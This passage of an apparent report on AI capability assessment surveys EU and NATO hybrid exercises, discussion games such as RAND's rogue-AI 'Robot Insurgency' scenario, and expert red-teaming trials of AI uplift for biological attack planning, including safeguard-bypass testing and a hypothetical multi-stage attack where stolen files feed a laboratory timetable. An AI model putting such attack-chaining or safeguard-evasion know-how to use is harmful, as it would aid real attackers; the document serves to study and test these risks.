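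Governments took part through national response cells. Ta Nea's *Ισχυρή ελληνική παρουσία στην ευρωπαϊκή άσκηση «EU IR 26 (PACE)»* (2026) lists the members of the Greek cell as the government's central office, 12 ministries, the cybersecurity authority, the intelligence service, the military staffs, and the commands for special warfare and natural disasters. The cell processed incoming information and decided what Greece needed to do. This made it partly a player, since a response cell normally just answers for absent organisations. Bringing so many agencies into one cell may have made coordination easier than in a real crisis, when they would first have to find out that they were all dealing with the same problem.

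The exercise coincided with a wave of real cyberattacks in Europe. Ta Nea mentions a breach of the Commission's personnel system and attacks on supermarket chains' refrigeration systems. Organisers have to label injects clearly at such times, or staff may mistake a real alert for part of the exercise. An AI developer would face the same problem if it ran a red-team exercise while its security staff were dealing with a real intrusion.

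### One scenario, two organisations

The EU and NATO share most of their members, but Austria and Ireland belong only to the EU, and the United States and Turkey only to NATO. Each organisation also has its own rules for classified information. They therefore use the Parallel and Coordinated Exercises (PACE) format, in which each manages the simulated crisis through its own procedures while their staffs keep in contact. They agreed a PACE plan for 2022 and 2023 and later extended it to 2024 and 2025, according to the EU and NATO's *Ninth progress report on the implementation of the common set of proposals* (2024). The 2026 exercise was also labelled PACE.

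The two staffs work in a similar way outside exercises. Between June 2023 and May 2024 they gave more than 50 briefings to each other's councils, committees and working groups. They also prepared two "parallel and coordinated assessments", one on threats to critical infrastructure and one on cooperation between Iran and Russia. As the name suggests, staff coordinate their assessments without merging them into one document.

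This format lets organisations cooperate without opening all their files to each other, but one side may hold back the detail that links two incidents. A biology laboratory and an AI developer could use the same format for a joint assessment, but comparing their conclusions would not reveal a wrong date in a file that one gave the other, so at least one grader would need access to the records on both sides of every handoff.

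Writing the injects also takes people from several organisations. Planning for MILEX 24, an EU military exercise, began in 2023, and the EEAS explains that exercise staff worked on the injects with the United Nations, the Red Cross, the EU's humanitarian aid department and the European Centre of Excellence for Countering Hybrid Threats. A multi-domain AI assessment would need a similar mix of writers, because a laboratory specialist will quickly notice an unrealistic laboratory file and may stop taking the scenario seriously.

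### What the organisers publish

NATO and the EU disclose very little about the results of their exercises. NATO offered no media access to CMX25. The Austrian parliament's public register gives only the title of the specifications for the 2026 EU exercise, *EU Integrated Resolve 2026 (PACE)* (Council of the EU, 2025). In May 2026, EU ambassadors rehearsed how they would invoke the EU's mutual defence clause after a massive hybrid attack. Info.sk's *EÚ sa pripravuje na najhoršie* reports that officials confirmed only that the scenario was fictional and realistic.

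Lithuania's vice minister of defence said that CMX "keeps our readiness on fleek" (Lithuanian Ministry of National Defence, 2025), and an Estonian official said that the 2024 EU exercise had given his country confidence. This praise does not help outsiders judge whether participants recognised the campaign, how long they took or what they got wrong.

Officials have good reasons for secrecy, since a list of failures would help a real attacker, but some public evaluation is possible. NATO's disaster response centre published an *Evaluation & Impact Report* on a 2025 civil emergency exercise in Bulgaria, and the US government released a summary of TOPOFF 2 that described serious failures. Independent evaluations of the CMX and Integrated Resolve series are rare, and their public record mainly shows who took part and which procedures they used.

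### The JATEC exercise

Journalists have reported in more detail on a smaller exercise at the NATO-Ukraine Joint Analysis, Training and Education Centre (JATEC) in Bydgoszcz, Poland. The three-day exercise became public in June 2026. According to the Financial Times' *Nato narrowly beats Russia-style enemy in cyber attack simulation*, Ukrainian officials played Karti, an authoritarian state, against a team defending its neighbour Perantsa. The teams played through a major flood, the hijacking of the banking system and a blackout caused by a cyberattack.

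In each crisis, the Karti team flooded social media with AI-generated messages that blamed Perantsa's government and offered Karti's help. The Perantsa team called for national unity and warned against looting. A panel that included academics and disinformation specialists scored both sides, and Karti lost narrowly in two of the three scenarios.

Jiwon Ma and Nidhi Ummettala of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute, drew lessons from the exercise in *AI Is Outpacing NATO's Hybrid Defense Playbook* (2026). They write that some participants joined remotely from their home countries and struggled to synchronise their responses across time zones. They want NATO to practise more often under these conditions, to combine infrastructure failures with AI-enabled disinformation, and to invite Australia, Japan, New Zealand and South Korea.

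The brief overstates the evidence for more practice, though more practice may well be a good idea. Ma and Ummettala apply to the NATO teams a remark by Yvonne Rötter, a German lieutenant colonel, that ministries "work beside each other but not with each other". In the Financial Times, she was describing government departments such as Germany's defence and interior ministries. The newspaper doesn't mention problems with time zones. The brief credits NATO with defending infrastructure, but the newspaper describes a contest over public communication. JATEC does not appear to have published an account that could settle these differences. Its list of articles for 2026, JATEC (2026), had nothing on the exercise by mid-July.

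Rötter said the Ukrainians were faster, more creative and better at using AI, but may have lost because they did not keep a consistent narrative with a few core messages. A Ukrainian participant disagreed, pointing out that Russia's core messages change every day. RBC-Ukraine's *Ukrainians playing Russia came close to beating NATO in cyber war exercise* (2026) attributes Rötter's criticism to the judges, which makes one official's opinion sound like the panel's verdict.

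If Rötter is right, AI helped the attackers produce messages but did not make those messages into a campaign. That distinction would matter for an AI assessment, but the exercise cannot confirm it because no Karti team played without AI. The attackers also had little integration work to do. The scenario included a blackout everyone could see, so they never had to turn a network specialist's results into something useful for propaganda.

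JATEC also had representatives on both teams in a NATO wargame about Russia. The Ukrainian Ministry of Defence's *JATEC takes part in NATO's development of strategic policy toward Russia* reports that the wargame's organisers used AI to generate scenarios, check decisions and forecast outcomes. If one system did all three, its forecasts may have repeated the assumptions it had built into the scenarios.

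### Incidents that are ambiguous one by one

Cyber Coalition, NATO's annual cyberdefence exercise, had about 1,300 participants from 29 allies and seven partner countries in 2025, according to The Record's *Amid rising threats, NATO holds its largest-ever cyberdefense exercise*. They worked through seven storylines. The most useful feature for AI assessment is that all seven were designed to stay below the threshold for collective defence under Article 5 of NATO's treaty.

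National teams often began with a small anomaly, such as a delay in satellite data, a strange fuel delivery record or a power-grid warning at an unexpected time. Each could be an accident, a crime or part of a hostile state's campaign, and the organisers designed the storylines so that countries had to share information to find out which. Participants also had to interpret media reports, some possibly from outlets run by the adversary, and decide when to alert civilian authorities or NATO.

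Some invented numbers show why sharing matters. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 5% chance that a campaign is under way, and each of the three anomalies is three times as likely during a campaign as in normal times. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by three for each anomaly:

- With one anomaly, the odds rise from 1:19 to 3:19, a probability of 14%.
- With all three, they rise to 27:19, a probability of 59%.

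An analyst who sees all three anomalies should raise the alarm, even though three countries that each see only one could reasonably do nothing. But this calculation assumes that the anomalies are independent when there is no campaign. If one storm could have caused both the satellite delay and the grid warning, the two together may be only slightly stronger evidence than one alone, and the probability of a campaign falls to about 32%.

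Participants in a hybrid exercise also consider a hostile campaign much more likely than they would in real life, because they know that the organisers have probably planned one. To correct for this, organisers should add incidents unrelated to the campaign and run some games with no campaign. They can then count false alarms as well as missed campaigns. If they counted only missed campaigns, a team that treated every broken cable as an attack would get a perfect score.

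If organisers gave some of the defending teams an AI system, they could also compare how many incidents each team needed to see before it correctly identified the campaign.

### Asking the red team for a campaign

To assess what AI adds to an attack, organisers could let the attackers decide which incidents belong together. Several combined red teams would get the same goal, budget and deadline, and half would also get an AI system. Each team would choose its own actions in every domain. The control cell would turn the results into injects for a fresh group of defenders, without improving the timing or filling gaps in the story.

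The organisers then need a way to test whether a campaign is coherent, meaning that its actions reinforce one another through their timing, target or content. In the four-stage example, a false rumour about the company's laboratory fits a week when the laboratory has visibly had trouble. A rumour about the chairman's private life would fail the test because it would work just as well in any other week.

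Organisers can measure this fit by exchanging stages between teams. Suppose two teams attack the same invented company, and the organisers show simulated customers every combination of attack and rumour. The invented figures below are the shares of customers who lose confidence in the company:

| | Team A's rumour | Team B's rumour |
|---|---|---|
| **Team A's attack** | 30% | 18% |
| **Team B's attack** | 16% | 24% |

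The matched pairs average 27% and the mismatched pairs 17%, so the fit between stages adds 10 percentage points. Every attack and every rumour appears in both averages, so a better rumour from one team would not by itself explain the gap. A gap of zero would mean that the teams had produced unconnected incidents. Comparing the gap for pairs of teams with AI and pairs without it would show whether the AI helped to connect the stages.

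The result depends on how realistic the customers are. The NATO StratCom COE, a centre that studies strategic communications, designed its SYNESIS 2026 exercise to link participants' efforts to effects on simulated audiences. An assessment could use a similar model, but its organisers should first check the model's predictions against real people's responses.

Defenders' opinions are a poor substitute for this test because a hybrid campaign is supposed to look like unrelated incidents. If defenders see no connection, the campaign may be well hidden or there may be no campaign. Judges with access to the red team's plans and logs have to decide which. They should assess whether the actions serve the same goal and not reward repeated slogans, because experts disagree about whether a campaign needs them, as the dispute over the Karti team's messages shows.

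Each red team should also give the judges a short plan before every stage, explaining how it expects its actions to contribute to the next stage. The judges need this in advance because people can easily invent a connection between unrelated events afterwards, and a language model can write a convincing one in seconds. The team should record any later changes to the plan and the reasons for them.

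## Discussion games about AI crises

In a discussion game about an AI crisis, participants talk through the crisis without operating any real systems. A game may need only a dozen people, a meeting room and two hours, while a large NATO or EU exercise can take many months to prepare, so organisers can repeat the game with different groups. A script, dice or an umpire determines what happens next, and the choice among them affects what the game can show about AI.

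### Script, dice or umpire

Although it is called a game, a seminar game works like FEMA's tabletop exercise. A facilitator leads a discussion of a story that the organisers wrote beforehand, and this script determines what happens. In *How to get your tabletop exercise started*, Hurley quotes a security researcher who says that companies without a clear aim end up "playing infosec Dungeons and Dragons" and have nothing to measure afterwards.

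Some organisers compare several futures instead of exploring just one. In March 2025, the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, and Canada's Privy Council Office asked about 30 officials, researchers and industry representatives to consider five versions of 2030, ranging from stalled AI progress to uncontrollable superintelligence. Cass-Beggs and da Mota explain in *AI National Security Scenarios* that this method deliberately sets aside which future is most likely. Such a workshop is therefore not evidence that any one of its futures will happen.

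In a matrix game, a player states an action and gives reasons why it should work, and the other players give reasons why it might fail. The umpire weighs the arguments, sets the odds and rolls dice to decide the outcome. The format suits an attack that crosses several fields, because nobody has to write detailed rules for biology or banking. Its weakness is that a persuasive player can talk the umpire into setting the odds too high.

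In free play with an umpire, each side chooses its own actions and the umpire rules on the results before the next turn. At the US Naval War College, players write orders and experts decide the outcome of each clash, as Compton, Sampson and Mroszczyk describe in *Rethinking Wargame Design and Analysis in the Modern Age*. For Global 21, a wargame with more than 700 participants, the college added simulation software to help decide which ships each side could find and track. An umpire has no comparable model for judging whether a chatbot can turn stolen files into a laboratory timetable, and would have to rely on opinion. The umpire can also cancel an inconvenient result, as the controllers of Millennium Challenge 2002 did.

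Software may not yet be able to replace human notetakers. Compton and colleagues tried using AI tools to analyse the game during play, and found that they can struggle to recognise which decisions matter. In a multi-domain game, the important decision might be a brief remark about an old file.

### One turn at the laboratory handoff

Suppose a group plays the four-stage example as a matrix game. The attackers have entered the company's network and copied a folder of files. Their player announces that they will use an AI system to turn the folder into a timetable of free laboratory machines by Friday, and gives three reasons why this should work:

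- The files list every machine.
- The AI system can read all the file formats.
- Four days is plenty of time.

The other players raise three objections. The newest schedule in the folder is two months old, nobody on the network team knows which machines the task needs, and the company may notice the theft and change its bookings.

Under the umpire's rule, an action succeeds if two dice total 7 or more, a 58% chance. Each good reason adds one to the total and each good objection subtracts one. The umpire accepts all three objections but only two of the reasons, because four days may not be enough. The attackers now need to roll at least 8, which lowers their chance to 42%.

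The players roll a 6. The umpire rules that they have a neat timetable for the wrong month and that the laboratory specialist will not notice the mistake until later. Play continues from that timetable, as an end-to-end run would.

The objections are more useful than the roll because testers can check two of them directly. They can give an AI system a folder with an old schedule and see whether it notices the date, and they can ask it which machines the harmless task needs. The roll provides no evidence about AI, since a 9 would have given the attackers a correct timetable with the same system.

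### Turning the odds into a forecast

The players' estimates can also serve as a rough forecast if organisers collect them properly. Before the argument starts, each expert should privately write down the chance that the attackers will complete the laboratory stage under different conditions. The figures below are invented:

| Expert | Stolen folder, no AI | Stolen folder, with AI | Reference timetable, with AI |
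|---|---|---|---|
| Network | 40% | 70% | 75% |
| Laboratory | 15% | 30% | 55% |
| Finance | 30% | 50% | 60% |
| Influence | 25% | 45% | 65% |
| AI | 20% | 60% | 80% |
| **Median** | **25%** | **50%** | **65%** |

The medians imply an uplift of 25 percentage points at this stage and a handoff ratio of 0.50 ÷ 0.65, or 0.77, so the experts expect the messy folder to reduce the attackers' successes by about a quarter. The network specialist, who hands the folder over, is much more optimistic than the laboratory specialist, who has to use it. Organisers should let the two explain their reasons and then ask everyone for a second estimate.

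A later test can show whose forecast was more accurate. Suppose attackers with AI start from the real folder 24 times and succeed 7 times. The Brier score is the average squared difference between a forecast and the result, counting success as 1 and failure as 0, so lower is better. The laboratory specialist's forecast of 30% scores 0.21 and the network specialist's 70% scores 0.37. A forecast of 50% would score 0.25. Organisers could give the laboratory specialist more weight next time, although one handoff is weak evidence of forecasting skill.

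Pooling forecasts doesn't remove errors that the experts share. Five experts who have read the same optimistic paper about AI may agree closely and all be wrong. A pooled forecast is good enough for choosing which handoff to test first, but not for deciding whether to release a model.

### RAND's Infinite Potential games

The largest series of discussion games about AI comes from RAND, a US research organisation. RAND says in *"Day After" AGI Games* that it has run "hundreds of immersive simulations". Five of its published reports cover 53 games in total. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a disputed term for a hypothetical kind of AI, often defined as one that can do any intellectual task at least as well as a person.

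A typical game lasts two hours and has 10 to 16 participants, who need no preparation. In many of the games, they play members of the Principals Committee, the senior officials who advise the US president on national security. An expert briefs them on a crisis, and a facilitator leads the discussion. In a second turn, the crisis changes, usually for the worse. RAND writes both turns in advance, which makes these seminar games.

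| Scenario | Games | What the script assumes | What participants wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot Insurgency | 4 | Rogue AI agents have spread through the world's networks | A quick way to identify the attacker, and backup systems |
| Viral Uplift | 10 | An AI-generated virus escapes and causes a pandemic | Better biological surveillance and early warning |
| Societal Warfare | 7 | China exploits anger about AI, then escalates to physical attacks | Faster attribution and clearer federal and state roles |
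| Two Moonshots | 6 | China pursues AGI within a year and a US company claims to have it | Ways to judge technical claims about AI |

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes the first of these in detail. In the opening turn, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. Participants thought that an attack by China would be an act of war and require action to protect Taiwan, but that if a rogue AI was responsible, they would need China's help to lock down networks. They could not easily do both, so all four groups concentrated on identifying the attacker.

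They also looked for steps that would make sense in either case, such as isolating suspect data centres and better defending critical infrastructure. All four groups wanted to shut down the most dangerous machines but doubted that the government could do so. In the second turn, the groups learned from the script that rogue agents were responsible, and every group wanted a private channel to China. One group pointed out that the agents might already have compromised the telephones.

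Repeating a discussion game with different groups makes its findings stronger. If four randomly chosen groups all raise a concern, organisers can say with 95% confidence that at least 47% of similar groups would raise it. If ten groups all raise it, the figure rises to 74%.

RAND did not choose the groups for its four Robot Insurgency games at random. Analysts from RAND and elsewhere filled 33 of the 50 places, and current and former government staff filled the other 17, 11 of them in the same game. Another group had nine junior analysts among its 12 members. RAND also gave participants possible courses of action to discuss, so some choices may have recurred because RAND had suggested them.

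*Viral Uplift* had more participants, 119 across ten games. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes a scenario in which several states and other groups race to get similar AI-enabled weapons after the accidental release. Participants debated whether AI is a "force multiplier" or a "game changer" for biological threats, and whether to restrict models or concentrate on dangerous groups. Those choices depend partly on how much AI helps an attacker, which could be measured in a capability assessment but not in a discussion.

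*Societal Warfare*, which RAND ran between June 2025 and April 2026, is the game that comes closest to simulating a multi-domain attack. Its scenario combines influence and cyber operations with physical attacks. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* reports that players struggled to tell protest from foreign interference and could not agree on a response quickly enough. State and local officials might face such a campaign first, without clear communication from federal agencies.

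These are useful observations about the players. RAND also reports that players "found" that hostile stories succeed because their audiences already distrust the government and AI companies, not because the stories are convincing. This may be right, but players acting as senior officials cannot establish it without an audience. Testing it would require simulated customers or real volunteers, as in the rumour tests for the four-stage example.

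In *Two Moonshots*, participants had to decide whether to believe technical claims. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that their advice depended on how much time they thought they had, which depended on what they meant by AGI. RAND's Rich Girven describes the series as a growing empirical base for understanding "the human side of AGI policy". This description is fair because the games record how people reason about AI's abilities without testing those abilities.

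The other 26 games dealt with economic and social disruption. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* again recommends a government capacity to evaluate advanced AI without relying on the companies' own reports. A capability assessment with independent graders could provide some of the evidence for such evaluations.

Some of the recurring gaps have little to do with AI. RAND's *Inverted Rook* (2026) describes a game in which banks, ports and the power grid come under attack during a war with China. The scenario does not rely on AI, yet its players also found that federal and local authorities needed clearer roles, a problem TOPOFF participants had more than 20 years earlier. To learn what AI changes, organisers could give half the groups the same crisis without AI and compare their decisions.

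Smith and colleagues propose a comparison that would also help AI developers. In future runs, participants may receive a fast way to identify the attacker, which would show whether this changes their decisions as much as earlier groups expected. Organisers could similarly give some groups a test result showing that an AI system usually fails at an important handoff. If those groups made the same decisions as the other groups, such results might matter less to officials than testers assume.

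### Exercises in Europe and with industry

RAND Europe, the UK's AI Security Institute and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec, used the same two-turn method in Germany, the Netherlands and France. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) reports that each session had 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional AI model that the participants' own government had funded, for large-scale cyberattacks.

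In the second turn, a competitor released an equally capable open-weight model with few safeguards, which anyone could download and run. Putting pressure on FlowGPT's developer would no longer solve the government's problem. Participants also had no agreed threshold for a national crisis, so they spent time debating what they faced instead of responding. They had to rely on the developer's own account of the risk.

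The second turn suggests that if one model refuses to help with a handoff, an AI assessment should let the red team try another model that its imagined attacker could obtain. Otherwise the assessment may treat one company's safeguard as a barrier to the whole attack.

The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a US non-profit organisation, held an exercise on AI and biology at the Munich Security Conference in February 2025. Its 14 participants worked in biotechnology, AI, public health and international security. *Safeguarding Against Global Catastrophe* (Severance, O'Prey et al., 2025) describes the scenario's three stages, or "moves". A pandemic spreads, investigators trace it to an extremist group that used AI biological design tools, and a vaccine becomes available after more than 60 million deaths.

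NTI's first finding is that the scenario is plausible. The participants' expertise gives this judgement some weight, but the organisers had already told them that the attack worked. The exercise was based on an epidemiological model, though the AI tools' contribution was scripted. NTI could have obtained better evidence by asking the experts privately, before revealing the outcome of each stage, how likely the attackers were to succeed with and without AI.

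CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* describes two US government exercises held in 2024, in which companies, federal agencies and international partners practised sharing information about attacks involving AI systems. In the second, AI companies and infrastructure operators tested a draft playbook for working together, so CISA could correct the draft before relying on it.

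Participants in a half-day US Army exercise considered a similar question about defence. Breaking Defense reports that executives from 14 technology companies discussed a crisis set in 2027 in which an adversary's AI adapts its attacks, arguably faster than people can respond. DVIDS's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense* adds that participants had to identify existing AI tools that could give the Army a decisive advantage. Companies that sell such tools know them well, but they have a reason to be optimistic, and their claims cannot be checked in a discussion.

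AI companies now hold their own crisis games. *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reported in October that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies were privately preparing for the public and political reaction to a catastrophic AI event. They expected the event to be a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet, power or water. OpenAI confirmed that its teams discuss a range of scenarios but said it does not treat them as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment.

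According to Curi, the planning is mainly about educating members of Congress, because the companies want to influence the laws that would follow a disaster. This is ordinary preparation for a company, but it provides no evidence about whether a model could help cause the disaster. The same executives could use their access to unreleased models to test the scenario's steps.

### Choosing which handoffs to test

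Discussion games can still improve capability assessments by suggesting pathways that testers have not thought to measure. Smith and colleagues argue that games are useful when researchers do not yet know which factors matter or how they relate. In NTI's scenario, for example, the extremists pose as a biotechnology company to obtain supplies. That step combines deception and business with biology, so a test of virology knowledge would not cover it.

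NTI's scenario writers devised that pathway and gave it to participants as part of the story. Organisers can therefore find pathways by writing a good script, before anyone plays. Organisers who also want players to discover new ones should use a matrix game or free play, in which the attackers can propose an action that nobody expected.

Real cases can add to the list. Curi cites the security company CrowdStrike's account of a hacker who allegedly used AI tools to steal data on tens of thousands of South Korean bank customers. The hacker then asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, for help finding places to sell the data. Curi does not say whether the answer was useful, so the case shows only that an attacker sought AI help with a handoff from cyber to finance.

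For each handoff, organisers should write down what one stage passes to the next, what could make it fail, and the odds experts give it with and without AI. They should first test the handoffs where the experts expect the greatest uplift or disagree most. In the four-stage example, both are true of the step from the stolen folder to the laboratory.

Organisers can also estimate how many pathways they have missed, with a method biologists use to count animals. Suppose two groups play separately. One lists 12 handoffs and the other lists 10, with 6 on both lists. If the groups worked independently and every handoff was equally easy to find, the estimated total is 12 × 10 ÷ 6, or 20. Together the groups found 16 different handoffs, so they missed about four.

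This estimate is probably too low, because some handoffs are easier to think of than others and people with similar training tend to think of the same ones. Two groups of network specialists might produce nearly identical lists and wrongly conclude that they had found almost every handoff. Organisers should include people from every domain in each group and recruit the groups from different institutions.

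## Expert red teams working with an AI system

In an expert red team, specialists use an AI system to plan or carry out part of an attack, and other experts grade the result. This gives stronger evidence than a discussion game. Most published exercises cover one domain. The best-documented exercise, which RAND ran in 2023, used models that are now long out of date.

### RAND's randomised exercise

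Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024), in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, tested whether language models helped people plan a biological attack. They formed 12 teams of three, called red cells, and suggested that each include a strategist, a biologist and someone experienced with language models. The cells played non-state attackers, such as a doomsday cult, in four scenarios that set out the attackers' aims and resources.

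Three cells worked on each scenario, with randomly assigned tools. One had only the internet, and the other two each also had one of two unnamed language models. Each cell had seven weeks, and up to 80 hours per member, to write an operation plan, and no laboratory work took place.

Four biology experts and four security experts marked the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless), each in their own field. They marked alone at first, then met for two days, heard the reasons for the highest and lowest marks, and gave final marks. RAND combined the two fields like this:

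viability = √(biological feasibility × operational feasibility)

Two marks of 3 give a viability of 3.0, but marks of 5 and 1 give only 2.2. A plan that fails in one field therefore gains little from being strong in the other.

| Tools | Red cells | Average viability |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 4 | 3.52 |
| Internet and model A | 4 | 3.64 |
| Internet and model B | 4 | 2.96 |

Overall, the cells with AI scored 0.22 points lower than those without. If AI made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 64% of the time. No plan was good enough to carry out. Model A refused many detailed questions, so its users went back to search engines. Model B answered more readily, but checking its answers took time.

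Mouton and colleagues' data cannot support their firm conclusion that planning such an attack was beyond the models of summer 2023. The published scores imply a 95% interval of about −1.2 to 0.8 points for the effect of AI, so a moderate benefit remained possible. The researchers say their sample could have detected a difference of about 1.0 points, but the usual significance test would have detected a true difference of that size only half the time. They estimate that detecting a difference of 0.22 points would take ten times as many cells.

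Walsh (2024), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, also pointed out that the same differences could have been statistically significant with more participants. He thought RAND overstated its result when it announced that language models do not increase the risk of an attack, because it had tested only planning. He made a similar complaint about an OpenAI study from the same period, which found that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift". Critics said that result would have been significant without a statistical correction that OpenAI applied.

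RAND ran three extra cells with AI on one scenario. Two had operational experience but little knowledge of biology or language models, and they scored 1.25 and 2.12. The third knew language models very well and scored 5.24, the highest of all 15 cells, mainly because its members read academic papers carefully, not because of the model. Only four experts marked this cell's plan, and they skipped the discussion that lowered the other plans' marks by more than half a point on average. Even so, who was on the team seems to have mattered more than access to AI.

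One cell's plan, especially relevant to handoffs, received 4.50 for operations, among the highest marks in the exercise, but only 1.25 for biology. The cell had misunderstood the biology and then built its operations on the mistake. The markers recorded this only as weak biology because they did not mark how well the biology and operations fitted together. If fit had its own mark, a plan that scored 4 for biology, 4 for operations and 1 for fit would have a geometric mean of 2.5 instead of 4.0.

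### Evaluations of newer models

RAND has since published work with very different conclusions. *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) argues that safety assessments create false confidence by using inadequate benchmarks and by assuming that attackers need practical knowledge they can't get from a model. It draws on past cases, so it does not replace the missing larger experiment. *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026) found that AI agents can take the first steps in using specialised biological software, whereas RAND's 2023 cells could use a model only through a chat window.

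Anthropic has run trials closer to RAND's design. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) describes one in which groups of 8 to 10 participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, while the other group also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The institute lists no such trial for six other developers, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

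In April 2026, Anthropic reported on expert red-teaming and two uplift trials in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, its published account of how it tested the model. An unofficial summary of the card gives the main results in *Section 2* and *CB Threat Models*. The trial participants were biologists with doctorates but no weapons expertise. In the virology protocol trial, plans written with the new model averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for an earlier model, Opus 4.6. *Claude Mythos Preview*, a page on an unofficial wiki, gives an average of 11.6 for people with only the internet. If that is right, plans written with the new model had fewer than half as many critical failures as those written with only the internet, a much clearer effect than any RAND found.

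Nobody in that trial produced a complete protocol. In the other trial, which used a catastrophic scenario, graders found no plan that was both highly uplifted by the model and likely to succeed. The expert red team said the model tended to over-engineer and could not reliably tell workable approaches from unworkable ones. This weakness would matter at a handoff, where someone has to decide whether a result is good enough to pass on.

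By June 2026, Anthropic was more worried, writing that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5*, a copy of the same system card, the company still judged that the model fell short of its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, but found this much less clear than for previous models.

Much of this judgement depends on human testers. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of a later model, found that most of Anthropic's case relied on the model's failures in expert and non-expert red-teaming. If the choice of testers affects results as much as it did at RAND, it could also affect which safeguards a developer thinks a model needs.

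### How developers organise outside experts

Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*, describe how OpenAI runs external red-teaming campaigns. Staff first decide which domains matter most for a new model, then recruit people with relevant expertise. They prioritised natural sciences, cybersecurity and autonomous behaviour for GPT-4, and misinformation and bias for the image generator DALL-E 3.

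OpenAI then chooses which version of the model to provide. An early version without safeguards shows what the model can do, although it may be harder to use, while a finished version shows what the public could get from it. RAND's model A refused so often that the exercise partly measured its safeguards. A multi-domain assessment should test both versions, because a refusal at one handoff could otherwise look like an inability to do the work.

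Instructions can be open-ended or specify a domain, an imagined attacker and a format for the results. Testers usually record their prompts, the model's answers, the level of risk, and the category or domain of each finding. OpenAI turns some of these findings into automated tests that it can repeat on later models.

Sorting findings by domain makes them easier to use, but a tester who discovers a link between two domains may not know where to report it. OpenAI's list of possible test areas does include "dangerous planning" and tool use, both of which could cross domains. Ahmad and colleagues also expect record-keeping to change as models call other systems. The simplest change would be to ask testers where their input came from and who could use the output.

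Red-teaming for recent models also tests safeguards. OpenAI reports that people inside and outside the company tried to bypass GPT-6 Astra's safeguards. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* says that the model is safer than its predecessor in severe scenarios where the risk comes from the context rather than an explicit request. Requests at a handoff often pose this kind of risk. For example, turning a folder of files into a timetable is harmless unless someone stole the folder for an attack.

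Even closely related kinds of red team seldom work together. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) cites a review of 99 papers on AI red teams and 69 on cyber red teams. None of the cyber papers mentioned a team that attacked an AI component, and none of the AI papers reported scanning for weaknesses in ordinary software. Sinha and colleagues want the two professions to merge, because components that are safe separately can be unsafe together. They also recommend consulting chemists or virologists on AI-assisted weapons.

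None of these accounts describes an exercise in which specialists in biology, cyber, finance and influence worked together on one scenario with an AI system. Consulting a specialist about one stage does not make that person a member of a combined red team. RAND's cells came closest, with a biologist and a strategist working on the same plan. Developers may have held such exercises without publishing them.

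### How instructions change the findings

Developers influence what testers look for partly by how they word the task. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviews 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, 38 manual and 190 automated. The instructions differed along 13 dimensions, including length, examples and how narrowly they defined the domain. Some told testers only to make the AI behave badly, while others named one risk area and listed its subcategories.

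The researchers then rewrote five real sets of instructions to name one of three kinds of harm at three levels of detail. A language model followed each of the 45 versions and attacked five models, one of which was the same model as the attacker, producing 20,812 usable results. These are the shares of attacks that succeeded:

| Harm named | Broad category | Subcategory | One specific harm |
|---|---|---|---|
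| Harm to autonomy | 19.2% | 18.9% | 15.3% |
| Physical harm | 14.6% | 13.1% | 12.5% |
| Psychological harm | 20.7% | 16.0% | 22.7% |

More specific instructions reduced success for two kinds of harm but not for psychological harm. The researchers suggest that a narrow goal leaves an attacker fewer approaches to try, and that naming a severe physical harm makes a well-guarded model more likely to refuse. Changing the named harm typically shifted the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24, nearly as much as changing the target model (1.31). When a red team reports few harms in one domain, the instructions may therefore be part of the reason.

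The experiment is a limited guide to human teams because the attackers were all the same language model, and the researchers measured whether attacks worked, not which topics the attackers explored. The researchers also analyzed the attacks as if they were independent, although 100 attacks shared each set of instructions, so they probably overstate how certain the smaller differences are.

Organisers of a combined red team should expect instructions with four domain headings to produce four separate lists of findings. They should describe the attackers' goal instead, and use the same wording in every arm. They could also ask half of the teams to look for links between specialists' work, then compare how many handoffs each half reports. Feffer and colleagues found more successful attacks when instructions included examples (21.7% against 14.4%), but organisers should choose examples carefully,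 because an example of a handoff could lead every team to the same one.

### A combined red team for the four-stage example

The team needs four specialists, one each for finance, networks, laboratory work and influence. It also needs a coordinator, who puts the stages in order, briefs the specialists and decides what to do when something goes wrong. The coordinator should be a capable organiser with no training in the four domains.

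| Role | Sees | May use AI |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist | The brief and files for one stage | No |
| Coordinator | The whole chain | Yes, in the AI arms |
| Control cell | The whole chain, but gives no advice | No |
| Graders | Outputs and logs, after the run | No |

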